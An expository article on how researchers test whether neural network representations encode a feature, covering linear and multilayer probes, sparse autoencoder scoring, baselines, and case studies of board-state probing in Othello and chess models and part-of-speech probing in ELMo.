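# Testing whether a learned representation encodes a feature: recovery scores, trained probes and their baselines

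## What it means to test whether a representation encodes a feature

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing it through a series of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers, its activations, which the next layer uses to compute its own. For a given input and a chosen layer, this list is the network's representation of the input, a vector h with perhaps a few hundred or a few thousand entries. Training adjusts the network until its outputs are good, but nobody assigns the entries a meaning, so researchers have to find out afterwards what, if anything, the activations stand for.

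Researchers usually choose a feature, a property of the input that they can write down as a label or a number for each example, and ask whether the representation encodes it. For example, they might ask whether the vector for a word encodes its part of speech, or whether the vector computed from a list of chess moves encodes which piece is now on e4. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, a critical review of the method, traces the practice to 2015, when two groups trained classifiers on word vectors to predict grammatical and semantic properties. Such a classifier is called a probe. Other researchers compute a recovery score, a graded measure of how closely some part of the representation, often a single unit or direction, already matches the feature. Probe results and recovery scores often disagree, and both can be high for a network that has learned nothing.

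### Probes and held-out data

To train a probe, researchers run the network on some thousands of labelled inputs, store the vectors, and fit a second, much smaller model that predicts the label from the vector. The network itself stays frozen: its weights do not change. For English part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, used a linear probe of the form

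ŷ = softmax(Ah + b)

where A has one row of weights per tag, b has one offset per tag, and softmax turns the 45 resulting scores into probabilities that sum to one. Training adjusts A and b step by step to lower the prediction error on the labelled examples. For a numerical feature the softmax drops out and the probe becomes a regression. A small multilayer probe (an MLP, for multilayer perceptron) puts a hidden layer in between:

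ŷ = softmax(W₂ g(W₁h))

where g replaces negative numbers by zero. A linear probe can only weigh the entries of h and add them up. If the feature is "exactly one of these two units is on", no linear probe gets it right in all four cases, while a multilayer probe with a couple of hidden units does. The price is size. With 1,000 entries in h and 45 tags, the linear probe has about 45,000 adjustable numbers; with 1,000 hidden units, the multilayer probe has over a million.

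Models of that size can fit meaningless labels. Even a yes/no linear probe on vectors of 1,000 entries can reproduce any labelling of 1,001 examples, even a random one, unless the vectors are arranged in some special way. Accuracy on the training examples is therefore no evidence that the vectors encode a feature, so researchers set aside a development set for choosing the probe's settings and a test set for the final score. A feature counts as decodable when a probe of a stated kind predicts it on held-out data.

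Held-out examples normally come from the same source as the training examples, which limits what testing a probe on them can rule out. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which studies models that turn images and instructions into robot actions, uses the term weak decodability for success on such examples. Strong decodability requires the same probe to keep working, without retraining, after the researchers change the input factors that the feature depends on.

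### Sparse autoencoders

Probes need labels. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that researchers train on the activations alone, to rewrite each one as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, give the standard form. An encoder computes z = σ(W_in h + b_in), where σ is a simple nonlinear function and z usually has several times as many entries as h. A decoder then rebuilds the activation as

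ĥ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

and training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries of z, which pushes most of them to zero on any one input. Each latent i thus has an activation zᵢ, which varies from input to input, and a direction dᵢ, which does not. Many latents turn out to be active on recognisable patterns, but nothing in the training objective mentions the feature a researcher cares about. Whether some latent matches it is a separate measurement.

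### The scores

Accuracy is the share of answers that are right. It misleads when a feature is rare. If 50 of 1,000 words have the feature, a probe that always answers "no" is 95% accurate, even though it identifies none of those 50 words.

Precision and recall don't count correct "no" answers. Suppose 50 of 1,000 words have the feature, and a detector answers "yes" on 40 words and is right on 30 of them. Its precision, the share of its "yes" answers that are correct, is 30/40 = 0.75. Its recall, the share of the true cases that it finds, is 30/50 = 0.60. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), here 0.67. A detector that always answers "no" has a recall of zero and, by convention, an F1 of zero, but its accuracy is 95%, close to the first detector's 97%.

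F1 can also mislead readers who don't know how common the feature is. If a feature is present in half of all inputs, always answering "yes" gives a precision of 0.5, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.67, the same score as the useful detector above.

For numerical features the usual score is R², or explained variance:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared deviations from the mean)

With true values 1, 2, 3, 4 and predictions 1.5, 2, 3, 3.5, the squared errors add up to 0.5 and the squared deviations from the mean add up to 5, so R² is 0.9. Predicting the mean every time gives an R² of 0, and predicting 4, 3, 2, 1 gives −3. Negative values also occur on held-out data. The same formula, with the sums taken over all entries of h, measures how well an SAE reconstructs h. A reconstruction with an R² of 0.99 can completely miss a feature that accounts for 1% of the variance.

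Cosine similarity compares two vectors' directions and ignores their lengths. It is the sum of the products of matching entries, divided by the product of the two lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3) it is 24/25 = 0.96, and for perpendicular vectors it is 0. Whether a value is high depends on the number of dimensions. Two random directions in 1,000 dimensions typically have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero, so 0.3 would be remarkable. But researchers often report the best match in a dictionary of many directions, and the best of 16,000 random directions reaches roughly 0.13 by chance.

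### Four things "encodes" can mean

*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) argues that a claim about linear representation is well defined only if it specifies the model, the place in the model, the definition of the feature and the dataset. In one of its examples, adding and subtracting GloVe word vectors solved 75% of the analogies in one test but under 30% in a larger test. Specifying all four does not determine how strong the claim is.

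In the weakest sense, a representation encodes a feature if some probe, however large, can predict the feature from it. A good held-out accuracy or R² is enough to show this, but a poor score, even from the best probe anyone has trained, doesn't show that the feature is not encoded, because another probe or more data might have done better. Barez and colleagues list concluding "not encoded" from low probe accuracy among the misuses of probing.

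More often, people say that a representation encodes a feature when a simple probe, usually a linear one, can recover it. The relevant measure is then the probe's held-out score, considered together with the probe's size and the amount of training data. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) defines decodability relative to a family of readouts and an error tolerance, so a feature that a nonlinear family can decode may not be decodable by a linear one. The next layer of a network typically starts by computing weighted sums of activations. Linear probes are therefore useful because they test for features that later layers could read with little computation.

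A third meaning is that a single unit or direction matches the feature. Recovery scores measure this match, for example by the F1 of the best latent, the correlation of the best unit, or the cosine between a learned direction and a known one. The weights of any yes/no linear probe also define a direction, so this claim adds something to a probe result only when the direction comes from a source other than the labels, such as a neuron or an SAE latent.

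A toy case shows how much the second and third meanings can differ. Let a feature y have variance 1, let n be unrelated noise with variance 99, and let two units hold a = n + y and b = n. A linear probe computes a − b and recovers y perfectly, with an R² of 1. The better single unit, a, has a correlation of only 0.1 with y, or an R² of 0.01. Both scores are correct, but the first measures how well y can be recovered from the two units together, and the second measures how well one unit tracks y alone. Someone who had only the second score would conclude that the feature was missing.

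Finally, "encodes" can mean that the network uses the feature to produce its output. The scores above don't measure this. A probe can read a number from a layer without error even if every later layer multiplies that number by zero, so that it never affects the output. Belinkov describes an experiment in which Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy trained models on data where the probed property could not help with the task, and found that probes could still learn to predict it. Testing whether the network uses a feature requires changing the representation and measuring the effect on the output, as in the experiments on EEG models described later. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) cites earlier work of this kind in which a property's probe score did not necessarily reflect its importance for the model's behaviour.

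### Floors, rivals and ceilings

Belinkov asks whether a hypothetical probe score of 87.8 is high or low. Answering this requires comparisons, because the score depends on the probe and the probing dataset as well as on the network and its training data. These comparisons serve three different purposes.

A floor baseline repeats the measurement where the learned feature should be absent. It keeps researchers from crediting the network's training with something that came from the architecture, the label frequencies or the probe. The crudest floor is to always guess the most common label, which accounts only for imbalanced labels. An untrained network with the same architecture and random weights is a much stricter floor, because its activations still depend on the input. Belinkov cites several studies in which probes decoded a good deal from random features. Shuffled labels test the probe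 instead of the network. So does the control task, which gives each word a fixed random label and is discussed later with the part-of-speech experiments. For a recovery score, the matching floor is a set of random directions.

A rival baseline is a simpler method given the same task, used to avoid crediting a new or complicated method for what a plain one also achieves. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues, 2020) measures how uncertain a word's part of speech remains after a probe is given the word's vector. In English the uncertainty starts at 3.61 bits (a bit is the uncertainty of one fair coin flip). Vectors from BERT, a language model whose vector for a word depends on the sentence around it, reduce it to 0.23 bits, a reduction of 94%. Vectors from fastText, which gives a word the same vector in every sentence, reduce it to 0.39 bits,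 a reduction of 89%, so most of the reduction BERT achieves is possible without information about the surrounding sentence.

The ceiling is a reference for the best attainable score. Without one, a middling score can look like a failure even when noisy labels or ambiguous inputs would limit any method. Researchers have used human performance, the best published result, or the score of a model trained on the task from the raw input. For a recovery score, the ceiling is often the score of a supervised probe on the full representation.

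We can interpret Belinkov's 87.8 by comparing it with a floor and a ceiling. If the untrained network scores 86 and the ceiling is 98, training has contributed 1.8 of the 12 points available. If the floor is 40 and the ceiling is 89, training has contributed 47.8 of the 49 points available.

### Why a strong probe can learn almost anything

If different inputs always produce different representations, the representation h determines the input. If the input also determines the label, some function maps h to the label, regardless of what the network learned. Hewitt and Liang concluded that when a representation loses no information, a sufficiently flexible probe with enough labelled examples can learn any task from it. High accuracy may then mean either that the representation already encodes the feature in an easily readable form or that the probe learned to compute the feature itself.

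Pimentel and colleagues treat probing as an estimate of mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing the representation reduces uncertainty about the label. They prove that BERT's vectors for a sentence hold exactly as much information about its grammar as the sentence does, because no processing step can add information about the label and a reversible step cannot remove any. Any probe gives only a lower bound on the mutual information, and the best-performing probe gives the tightest bound, so on this view the common preference for simple probes is a mistake. They also conclude that we would learn about the language from a perfect probe, but nothing about the representation.

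The theorem assumed that no two representations coincide. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved this for decoder-only transformers, the architecture of the GPT models. Under mild conditions, different texts give different vectors at the last position with probability one, both at random initialisation and after any finite number of training steps. They also compared about five billion pairs of texts and found no collisions. From the activations of one layer of GPT-2 Small, they rebuilt 100 texts of 20 tokens each without error. For these models, then, the weakest meaning of "encodes" is almost uninformative, because it holds for every feature that the text determines, even before training.

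Because real probes learn from limited data, it is still meaningful to ask whether a representation encodes a feature. In Basque, Pimentel and colleagues found 0.36 bits of uncertainty about the feature left with BERT and 0.29 with fastText. These figures can't measure the information in the vectors, because BERT's vector determines the word and so holds at least as much information as the word alone. BERT's vectors were harder for the probe to learn from with about 73,000 training words. Pimentel and colleagues took such results as a reason to study how easily a feature can be extracted, but they didn't offer a measure of this. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) later proposed a measure that depends on the amount of data, so that processing an input can increase the information a learner gets from it.

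Restricting the probe also helps, but not enough on its own. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026), in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, point out that a random feature map, if it is rich and wide enough, allows an accurate linear readout of almost any smooth target. A linear probe's score, like a large probe's, should therefore be compared with the score the same kind of probe gets on an untrained network.

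## Board positions in chess and Othello models

Board games suit these measurements because a short program can compute the correct label for every square after every move. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a language model only on lists of Othello moves and tested whether its activations encode the board. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A legal move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs then change colour. The move list therefore shows where the players put their discs, but each disc's current colour depends on all the flips since then.

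The network is a GPT-style transformer with eight layers, vectors of 512 entries and about 25 million weights. It reads each move as one of 60 symbols, one for each square except the central four, and is trained only to predict the next move. Li and colleagues trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on human championship games. On new games, the first copy's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship copy and 93.29% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain the first copy's low error rate, because it was still only 0.02% when Li and colleagues removed every training game that began with one particular opening move out of the four possible.

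*Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (Karvonen, 2024) extended the experiment to chess. The smaller of its two networks has the same dimensions as the Othello network, but its input is the written record of a game ("1.e4 e5 2.Nf3"), and it predicts the next character. After training on 16 million human games from Lichess, it made legal moves 99.6% of the time.

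### "Mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

Li and colleagues trained a probe for each Othello square, with three possible answers: black, white or empty. Always answering "empty" is wrong 47% of the time. The probes had the following error rates, with the range covering the eight layers:

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
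| Linear | 26.7–28.9% | 23.6–24.3% | 20.4–23.1% |
| Multilayer | 25.4–26.4% | 9.4–12.8% | 1.7–11.3% |

On the untrained network, the multilayer probe did little better than the linear one, so the probe's size alone can't explain its low error on the trained networks. Li and colleagues concluded that training had produced a representation of the board, but not one with a simple linear form.

A linear probe could get a score close to those reported here without detecting disc colour. It can easily detect which squares are occupied, because a square is occupied once its symbol has appeared in the move list. If it then guessed colours at random, it would be wrong on half of the 47% of squares that hold a disc, or about 23.5% of all squares. The linear probes on the trained networks had errors of 20.4 to 24.3%, so they recovered very little about colour.

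In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) took the network that Li and colleagues had trained on random games and changed only the labels. They labelled each disc "mine" if it belonged to the player about to move and "yours" otherwise, instead of black or white. The best linear probe was 99.6% accurate with these labels. With the black and white labels, their linear probes reached 75.0% and their multilayer probes 98.7%.

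A little algebra explains the difference. For one occupied square, let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 if it doesn't. Let t be +1 when it is black's turn and −1 when it is white's. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ, so its colour is the product

c = m × t

If the network stores m and t along two separate directions, a linear probe can easily read m. But c is negative when exactly one of m and t is negative, a pattern that a multilayer probe can detect but a linear probe can't. Another remedy, which Karvonen used for chess, is to train one linear probe for black's turns and another for white's. Each probe then sees only one value of t, so c either always equals m or is always its opposite.

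The two linear results are compatible because they concern different features of the same board. Anyone who had tried only the labels black and white would have concluded that the network doesn't represent the discs linearly. Nanda and colleagues warn of "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network. They also doubt that there is always a fact about which labels are natural. If a unit in a model of gravity held the square of the distance between two objects, we could call it a nonlinear representation of distance or a linear representation of squared distance.

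*Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the Othello experiment with seven families of language models, including LLaMA-2 and Qwen2.5, and reported further evidence that such models learn the board. The choice of labels and baseline matters more for interpreting the scores than this replication does.

### What the move list already gives away

Published accuracies for linear probes on untrained Othello networks differ widely. Li and colleagues report 71 to 73%, while Nanda and colleagues report only 34 to 37%. Guessing that every square is empty is right 53% of the time, and in Nanda and colleagues' own tests, guessing each square's most common state at that point in the game was right 61.8% of the time. A well-fitted probe should come close to these figures even if the activations are of little use, so the 34 to 37% result probably reflects how they fitted the probe.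 Subtracting it from the 99.6% accuracy on the trained network would exaggerate what training contributed.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, computed a floor that involves no network at all. Garg fitted standard prediction models to summaries of the move list that leave out all flips, and measured how well they predicted the state of each square:

- The move number and the position of the square gave an accuracy of 0.62.
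- Adding whether either player had used the square in the last four moves raised it to 0.66.
- Adding who had placed a disc there, and how long ago, raised it to 0.80.

The last summary describes the board as it would look if discs never changed colour. Because the full move list determines the board, the maximum score is exactly 1, and scoring above 0.80 requires working out which discs have flipped.

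Garg then trained new probes on the Othello network. A linear probe for black, white and empty scored 0.745, which is below the floor. A linear model using the same summary as the floor scores 0.76, so the probe's shortfall isn't due only to the fact that the floor uses a more flexible model. A multilayer probe scored 0.89, covering 45% of the distance from floor to ceiling. For "mine" and "yours", the linear probe scored 0.986 against a floor of 0.81, covering 92% of the distance.

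The early linear probes seemed to recover slightly more of the board from a trained network than from an untrained one, but they recovered no more than a record of who placed which disc would provide. The relabelled probe scores well above that record. Garg's exact percentages are less certain than this difference between the probes. The probes had only about 4,700 training positions per square, so more data might raise their scores, and a baseline that also roughly estimated flips would score higher than the record alone.

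For chess, Karvonen's linear probes classified each square as one of 13 states: empty, or one of six kinds of piece on either side. The best probe was 99.1% accurate on the trained eight-layer network and 75.0% accurate on an untrained one. Accuracy on the untrained network was this high mainly because most squares are empty. Its F1 score was 0.82 for empty squares, but only 0.52 for the mover's own knights and 0.49 for the mover's own bishops. On the trained network, all three scores were above 0.99. The baseline for pieces is therefore much lower than the overall accuracy suggests, so training contributes more to identifying them.

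### Scoring sparse autoencoder latents against the board

Supervised probes learn to find the board from labels that researchers provide. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) find it without labels. They trained more than 500 SAEs on each of the two networks, using activations taken after the sixth layer. Each SAE had 4,096 or 8,192 latents.

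They first listed board-state properties, which are yes/no questions that a program can answer from the board, such as "is there a white knight on f3?" Chess has 12 kinds of piece and 64 squares, which gives 768 properties. Othello has two kinds of disc and also 64 squares, which gives 128. They used only the moments just before white's move, so that "mine" always meant white in chess.

The next step turns each latent into a yes/no detector. Latent i counts as on when its activation exceeds a fraction t of the largest activation it ever reaches:

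φᵢ = 1 if zᵢ > t × max zᵢ, and 0 otherwise

Karvonen and colleagues tried t from 0 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1 and kept the best result, usually at 0.2 or below. They then computed two scores.

Coverage takes one property at a time. It finds the latent with the highest F1 for that property, and averages these best scores over the list:

coverage = (1/|G|) Σ max F1(φᵢ, g)

Here G is the list of properties, the sum is over the properties g in G, and the maximum is over all latents i. Coverage is 1 only if every property has a latent of its own that detects it perfectly.

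Board reconstruction measures how well the latents together predict the board. Karvonen and colleagues used 1,000 games to list, for each property, every latent with a precision of at least 0.95. On 1,000 other games, they predicted that a property was true whenever any of its listed latents was on. They compared the predicted board for each position with the real one by F1, ignoring empty squares, and averaged the scores over the positions. A latent can be listed for several properties, and it doesn't need high recall for any of them.

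*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders with Board Game Models*, a blog post by the first author, explains this choice. Earlier work on Othello had looked for latents with both high precision and high recall, and had found them for only 33 of 192 square states. But studies had found that chess experts remember realistic arrangements of pieces well and random ones badly, which suggested that a network might also store arrangements instead of single squares. The post describes a latent for one such arrangement. Whenever it is active, there is a 98% chance of a white knight on f3 and a 79% chance of a black bishop on g4. Above half of the latent's maximum activation, the chance of the bishop also rises to 98%.

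The best scores were as follows:

| Method | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on the untrained network | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Linear probe on the trained network | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

On coverage, the chess SAE scores 43% of the way from the first row (the floor) to the last row (the ceiling), and the Othello SAE scores 35%. On reconstruction, they score 87% and 96%. The reconstruction scores suggest that the SAEs capture most of the board, although coverage alone could suggest that they miss most of it.

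Coverage has a higher floor in Othello partly because the average property is true more often than in chess. Discs occupy about 47% of the squares and come in two kinds, so an average Othello property is true about 23.5% of the time. A detector that always predicted "true" could have an average F1 of up to 0.38. In chess, at most 32 of the 768 properties are true at once, and the same detector would score no more than 0.08. An Othello coverage of 0.52 is therefore less impressive than a chess coverage of 0.48.

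### One feature, three latents

Suppose that 300 of 10,000 chess positions have a white knight on f3, and that three latents each fire on a different 100 of them and nowhere else. Each latent has a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/3, so

F1 = 2 × 1 × (1/3) / (1 + 1/3) = 0.5

Coverage uses only the best single latent, so its score for this property is 0.5. Reconstruction uses all three latents, because none of them is active when the property is absent. At least one is active in each of the 300 positions where the property holds, so their union has an F1 of 1.

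A linear probe can also be perfect here. Suppose the network adds the same vector u to its activations whenever there is a knight on f3, and nothing else changes the activations along u. A probe that measures the component along u is then always correct. The SAE may still learn three latents with directions u + v₁, u + v₂ and u + v₃, where each v represents a different arrangement of the surrounding pieces. The sparsity penalty encourages this because activating one latent for a common arrangement often incurs a smaller penalty than activating a separate latent for each piece. In this example, the coverage of 0.5 reflects how the SAE divided up the positions and isn't evidence that anything is missing from the network.

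With k latents instead of three, each fires on 1/k of the cases and has an F1 of 2/(k + 1). Nine latents would lower the property's coverage to 0.2, while reconstruction and the probe would stay at 1. The chess averages of 0.48 and 0.85 are about what we would expect if an SAE split many properties roughly three ways, although other patterns could also produce them.

Coverage can also be higher than reconstruction. A latent with a precision and recall of 0.9 has an F1 of 0.9, but it contributes nothing to reconstruction because its precision is below 0.95. For the property "the player to move can give check", Karvonen and colleagues found a coverage of 0.54 and a reconstruction score of 0.27. They explain the gap by saying that few latents are precise enough for this property, although at least one detects it moderately well.

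Neither score shows that the SAE was necessary, so the blog post adds a baseline that applies the same procedure to the neurons in the network's sixth layer, without an SAE. The neurons did surprisingly well, especially for Othello, though the SAEs reconstructed the board better. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) describes individual neurons in the Othello network by logical rules about the board, which may explain why the neurons did so well.

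The probes beat the SAEs on every score in the table, but the comparison favours the probes. They are trained on exactly the properties listed, while an SAE's latents may represent arrangements that are not on the list. *How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025), which also compares the two methods on an Othello network, argues that SAEs are better for studying how features combine and that probes mainly detect what is useful for classification. A probe is still the better choice for testing only whether the board can be recovered.

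### The missing floor and the choice of properties

In their main results, Karvonen and colleagues report an SAE on the untrained network but no linear probe on it. An appendix includes that probe for chess, where it reaches an F1 of 0.26 for piece positions, so most of the trained network's 0.98 depends on training. The appendix gives no such figure for Othello, so Garg's baseline is the better guide there.

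The same appendix covers properties that matter for strategy. For these the floor varies enormously:

| Property | Probe, trained | Probe, untrained | Coverage, trained | Coverage, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Player to move has a queen | 1.00 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player to move may still castle | 1.00 | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.13 |
| Player to move can give check | 0.93 | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.52 |
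| Player to move attacks two major pieces at once | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| A piece is pinned to its king | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

Coverage for "has a queen" is nearly perfect at 0.96, but an SAE on a model with random weights reaches 0.93. Queens tend to disappear as a game goes on, so even a rough estimate of the move number helps predict whether one is still on the board. Training contributes more to the probe score for attacks on two pieces, though that score is much lower.

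In the "can give check" row, the best latent on the untrained network has an F1 of 0.52, while a trained probe reaches only 0.19. This is probably because coverage selects the latent and threshold with the highest F1, which favors predicting "yes" often. A probe trained to predict the label accurately will mostly predict "no" if the property is uncommon and the activations contain little information about it. Each method therefore needs its own untrained-network baseline. Comparing the trained network's best latent, at 0.54, with the probe's baseline of 0.19 would suggest that training the network raised F1 by 0.35, when coverage rose by only 0.02.

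Even for plain piece positions, the baseline score depends on which squares the researchers count. Karvonen and colleagues left out pieces that were still on their starting squares, because the position in the text is already a good guide to whether they have moved. They tested this decision on an SAE trained after the first layer, where linear probes find very little of the board. Its reconstruction score was 0.01 without the unmoved pieces and 0.52 with them. Leaving them out thus removed most of what a network could get right without tracking the game. On the trained network, leaving out both unmoved pieces and empty squares lowered the linear probe's F1 only from 0.99 to 0.98. The decision probably also explains why the probe on the untrained network scores 0.26 here, when Karvonen's earlier F1 scores on an untrained network were 0.48 or higher for every kind of piece.

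The list of properties also affects the highest score that latents can reach. If the researchers had listed the three arrangements in the knight-on-f3 example as separate properties, the same three latents would each have had an F1 of 1. According to the blog post, nobody knows the highest coverage an SAE should reach, and one that represents the network faithfully might score well below 1. The probe's 0.98 is a good ceiling for recovering the board, but there is no reason to expect individual latents to match it.

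The appendix lists the best SAE scores for chess piece positions as 0.41 for coverage and 0.67 for reconstruction, while the main results list 0.48 and 0.85, with no explanation for the difference. Both pairs are far above the untrained scores. Reconstruction is also well above coverage in both pairs, but the exact size of that gap is uncertain.

### From reading the board to predicting moves

Li and colleagues tested whether the network uses its representation of the board by changing the activations until their multilayer probe classified one disc as a different colour. They then compared the network's top predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The predictions averaged 0.12 errors per position, counting both missed legal moves and predicted illegal ones, compared with 2.68 without the change. Nanda and colleagues got a similar result, 0.10 errors against 2.72,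 just by adding the linear probe's direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations.

In chess, Karvonen removed a piece from the network's representation by subtracting a probe direction, without changing the text of the game. After this change, 90.4% of the smaller network's moves were legal on the board without that piece, up from 41.0%. These experiments are good evidence that the networks use something close to what the probes read, but they don't show that the networks always rely on it. Nanda and colleagues found that in the second half of Othello games, the network often settled on the legal moves before the layer where their probes could read the whole board correctly.

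Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, tested whether chess networks use the board state that a linear probe decodes from them. They trained 24 networks and had each one play black against an opponent that made only legal moves but tried to provoke an illegal reply. All 24 networks sometimes replied illegally. One version of the opponent chose the move after which the probe decoded the board least accurately. This opponent should have been effective if the networks relied on the decoded board state. But against all 12 networks trained on random games, it provoked illegal replies less often than an opponent that moved at random. For the network with standard training on 10 million games, the rates were 54% with the probe-based opponent and 67% with the random one. Balogh and Jelasity concluded that in most of their models, the board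 state decoded by the probe plays no causal role in the predictions.

The choice of layer may partly explain why this seems to conflict with the earlier experiments. Balogh and Jelasity attached their probes to the last layer. When Karvonen removed a piece at a single layer of the smaller network, the share of legal moves was 85.5% for the best middle layer and 42.5% for the last layer, barely above the 41.0% without any change. The last layer may still carry the board in readable form after the network has finished using it. A successful intervention on the middle layers therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe on another layer reads something the network uses.

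*From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) examines the rules of the game rather than the state of the board. It trained linear probes on the original Othello network to distinguish legal moves from three kinds of illegal ones: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one that traps nothing, and making a move that only the opponent could make. It also introduced a detector that needs no labelled violations. The detector measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next and checks whether these distances change around the suspect move. Its score is the probability that a random illegal move gets a higher value than a random legal one, so chance is 0.5. It scored about 0.68 on the raw activations and did better, at about 0.75, on the latents of the best of eight kinds of SAE.

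A program that looks for repeated symbols would be a useful baseline here as well. The four centre squares have no symbols of their own, so every move onto an occupied square repeats a symbol already in the move list. The program would therefore catch all of these violations without a network. Cao and colleagues' detector scored only about 0.60 on these moves, compared with 0.76 on moves that trap nothing, and their linear probes also had the most trouble telling these moves apart from legal ones.

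## Part-of-speech tags in ELMo, tested against random labels and an untrained network

For the Othello networks, a simple record of the moves was enough to predict much of the board. Part-of-speech tags are similarly easy to predict, because most words take the same tag nearly every time they occur. In a standard corpus of Wall Street Journal articles with 45 tags, a lookup table that gives each word its most common tag is right 89.9% of the time. A probe can therefore improve on the table by only about ten percentage points.

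Zhang and Bowman (2018), in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*, found that an untrained network gets a good part of those ten points. To find out which training task teaches a network the most grammar, they trained LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary, on four different tasks. The best was a bidirectional language model, which joins two networks, one predicting each word from the words before it and the other from the words after it. For comparison, they kept an LSTM with random weights. They trained a probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units on each network's vectors, using all of the roughly 40,000 labelled sentences, then 10% of them, then 1%.

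| Labelled sentences used | Lookup table | Untrained network | Trained language model | Gap between networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 89.9% | 93.7% | 96.9% | 3.2 |
| 10% | 88.6% | 90.5% | 96.1% | 5.6 |
| 1% | 81.8% | 74.5% | 94.8% | 20.3 |

The language model was trained on 63 million sentences, and each score comes from the better of the network's two LSTM layers. With all the labels, that training seems to add only three points over the untrained network. It adds twenty when there are only about 400 labelled sentences, and the untrained network then scores below the lookup table.

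Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that an untrained LSTM still mixes each word's vector with those of its neighbours, in a random but fixed way. Given enough labelled examples, a probe can memorise which combinations of words go with which tag. They checked this by training probes to name a nearby word, from a set of about 1,000, instead of a tag. Probes on the untrained LSTM did better than those on any trained one, so the trained networks' lead in tagging can't come from keeping a better record of the surrounding words.

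### One random tag per word

Hewitt and Liang measured memorisation directly with a control task. They assigned each distinct word in the vocabulary one of the 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely than rare ones, and relabelled the whole corpus so that every occurrence of a word had the same tag. If "run" was assigned "adverb", for example, it was labelled an adverb in both "a long run" and "they run". They then trained the same kind of probe on the same vectors to predict the new tags, and tested it on held-out sentences.

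No network can have learned these random tags in advance, so the probe can succeed only by identifying the word and memorising its tag. The highest possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occur in the probe's training data. Each word has to keep the same tag throughout, because if every occurrence got a new random tag, a probe could learn nothing that applied to new sentences and would score at chance.

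Selectivity is the difference between the two scores:

selectivity = accuracy on the real tags − accuracy on the random tags

Hewitt and Liang applied this to ELMo, a bidirectional language model that builds a vector for each word from its spelling and passes it through two LSTM layers. On the first layer they got these results:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
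| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Two hidden layers, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 93.2% | 4.2 |
| Linear, rank 10 | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |
| Two hidden layers, 10 units | 97.2% | 81.7% | 15.4 |

The linear probe already memorises many of the random tags, and adding a hidden layer raises its score by 21.6 points on those tags but only 0.1 on the real ones. This suggests that the extra 0.1 could just as well come from the probe as from information in ELMo that a linear probe can't reach.

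The two kinds of probe also made different mistakes. The multilayer probe was better at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment". But it often mistagged "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name, a mistake the linear probe made much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the multilayer probe detected signs of "plural" and "name" separately and combined them itself, which would make it a less faithful guide to what ELMo represents.

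### Which limits on the probe helped

Narrowing the probe was the best way to raise selectivity. A rank-10 linear probe, for example, reduces the vector to ten numbers and computes all 45 tag scores from them. In a probe with a hidden layer, cutting that layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by 0.1 points. Training on fewer sentences also raised selectivity. Weight decay, a penalty on large weights, did so only at some strengths.

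Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes at the time, but it mostly failed. A dropout rate of 0.4 raised the linear probe's selectivity from 26.0 to 29.8 but lowered the one-hidden-layer probe's from 4.5 to 4.1. Stopping training early made little difference for tagging.

A rank-10 linear probe has the same number of weights as a probe with one hidden layer of 10 units. Yet the second learned 80.6% of the random tags and the first only 64.0%, so the number of weights is a poor guide to how much a probe can memorise. (One passage in the paper gives the multilayer probes 45 units, not 10, which would weaken this comparison.)

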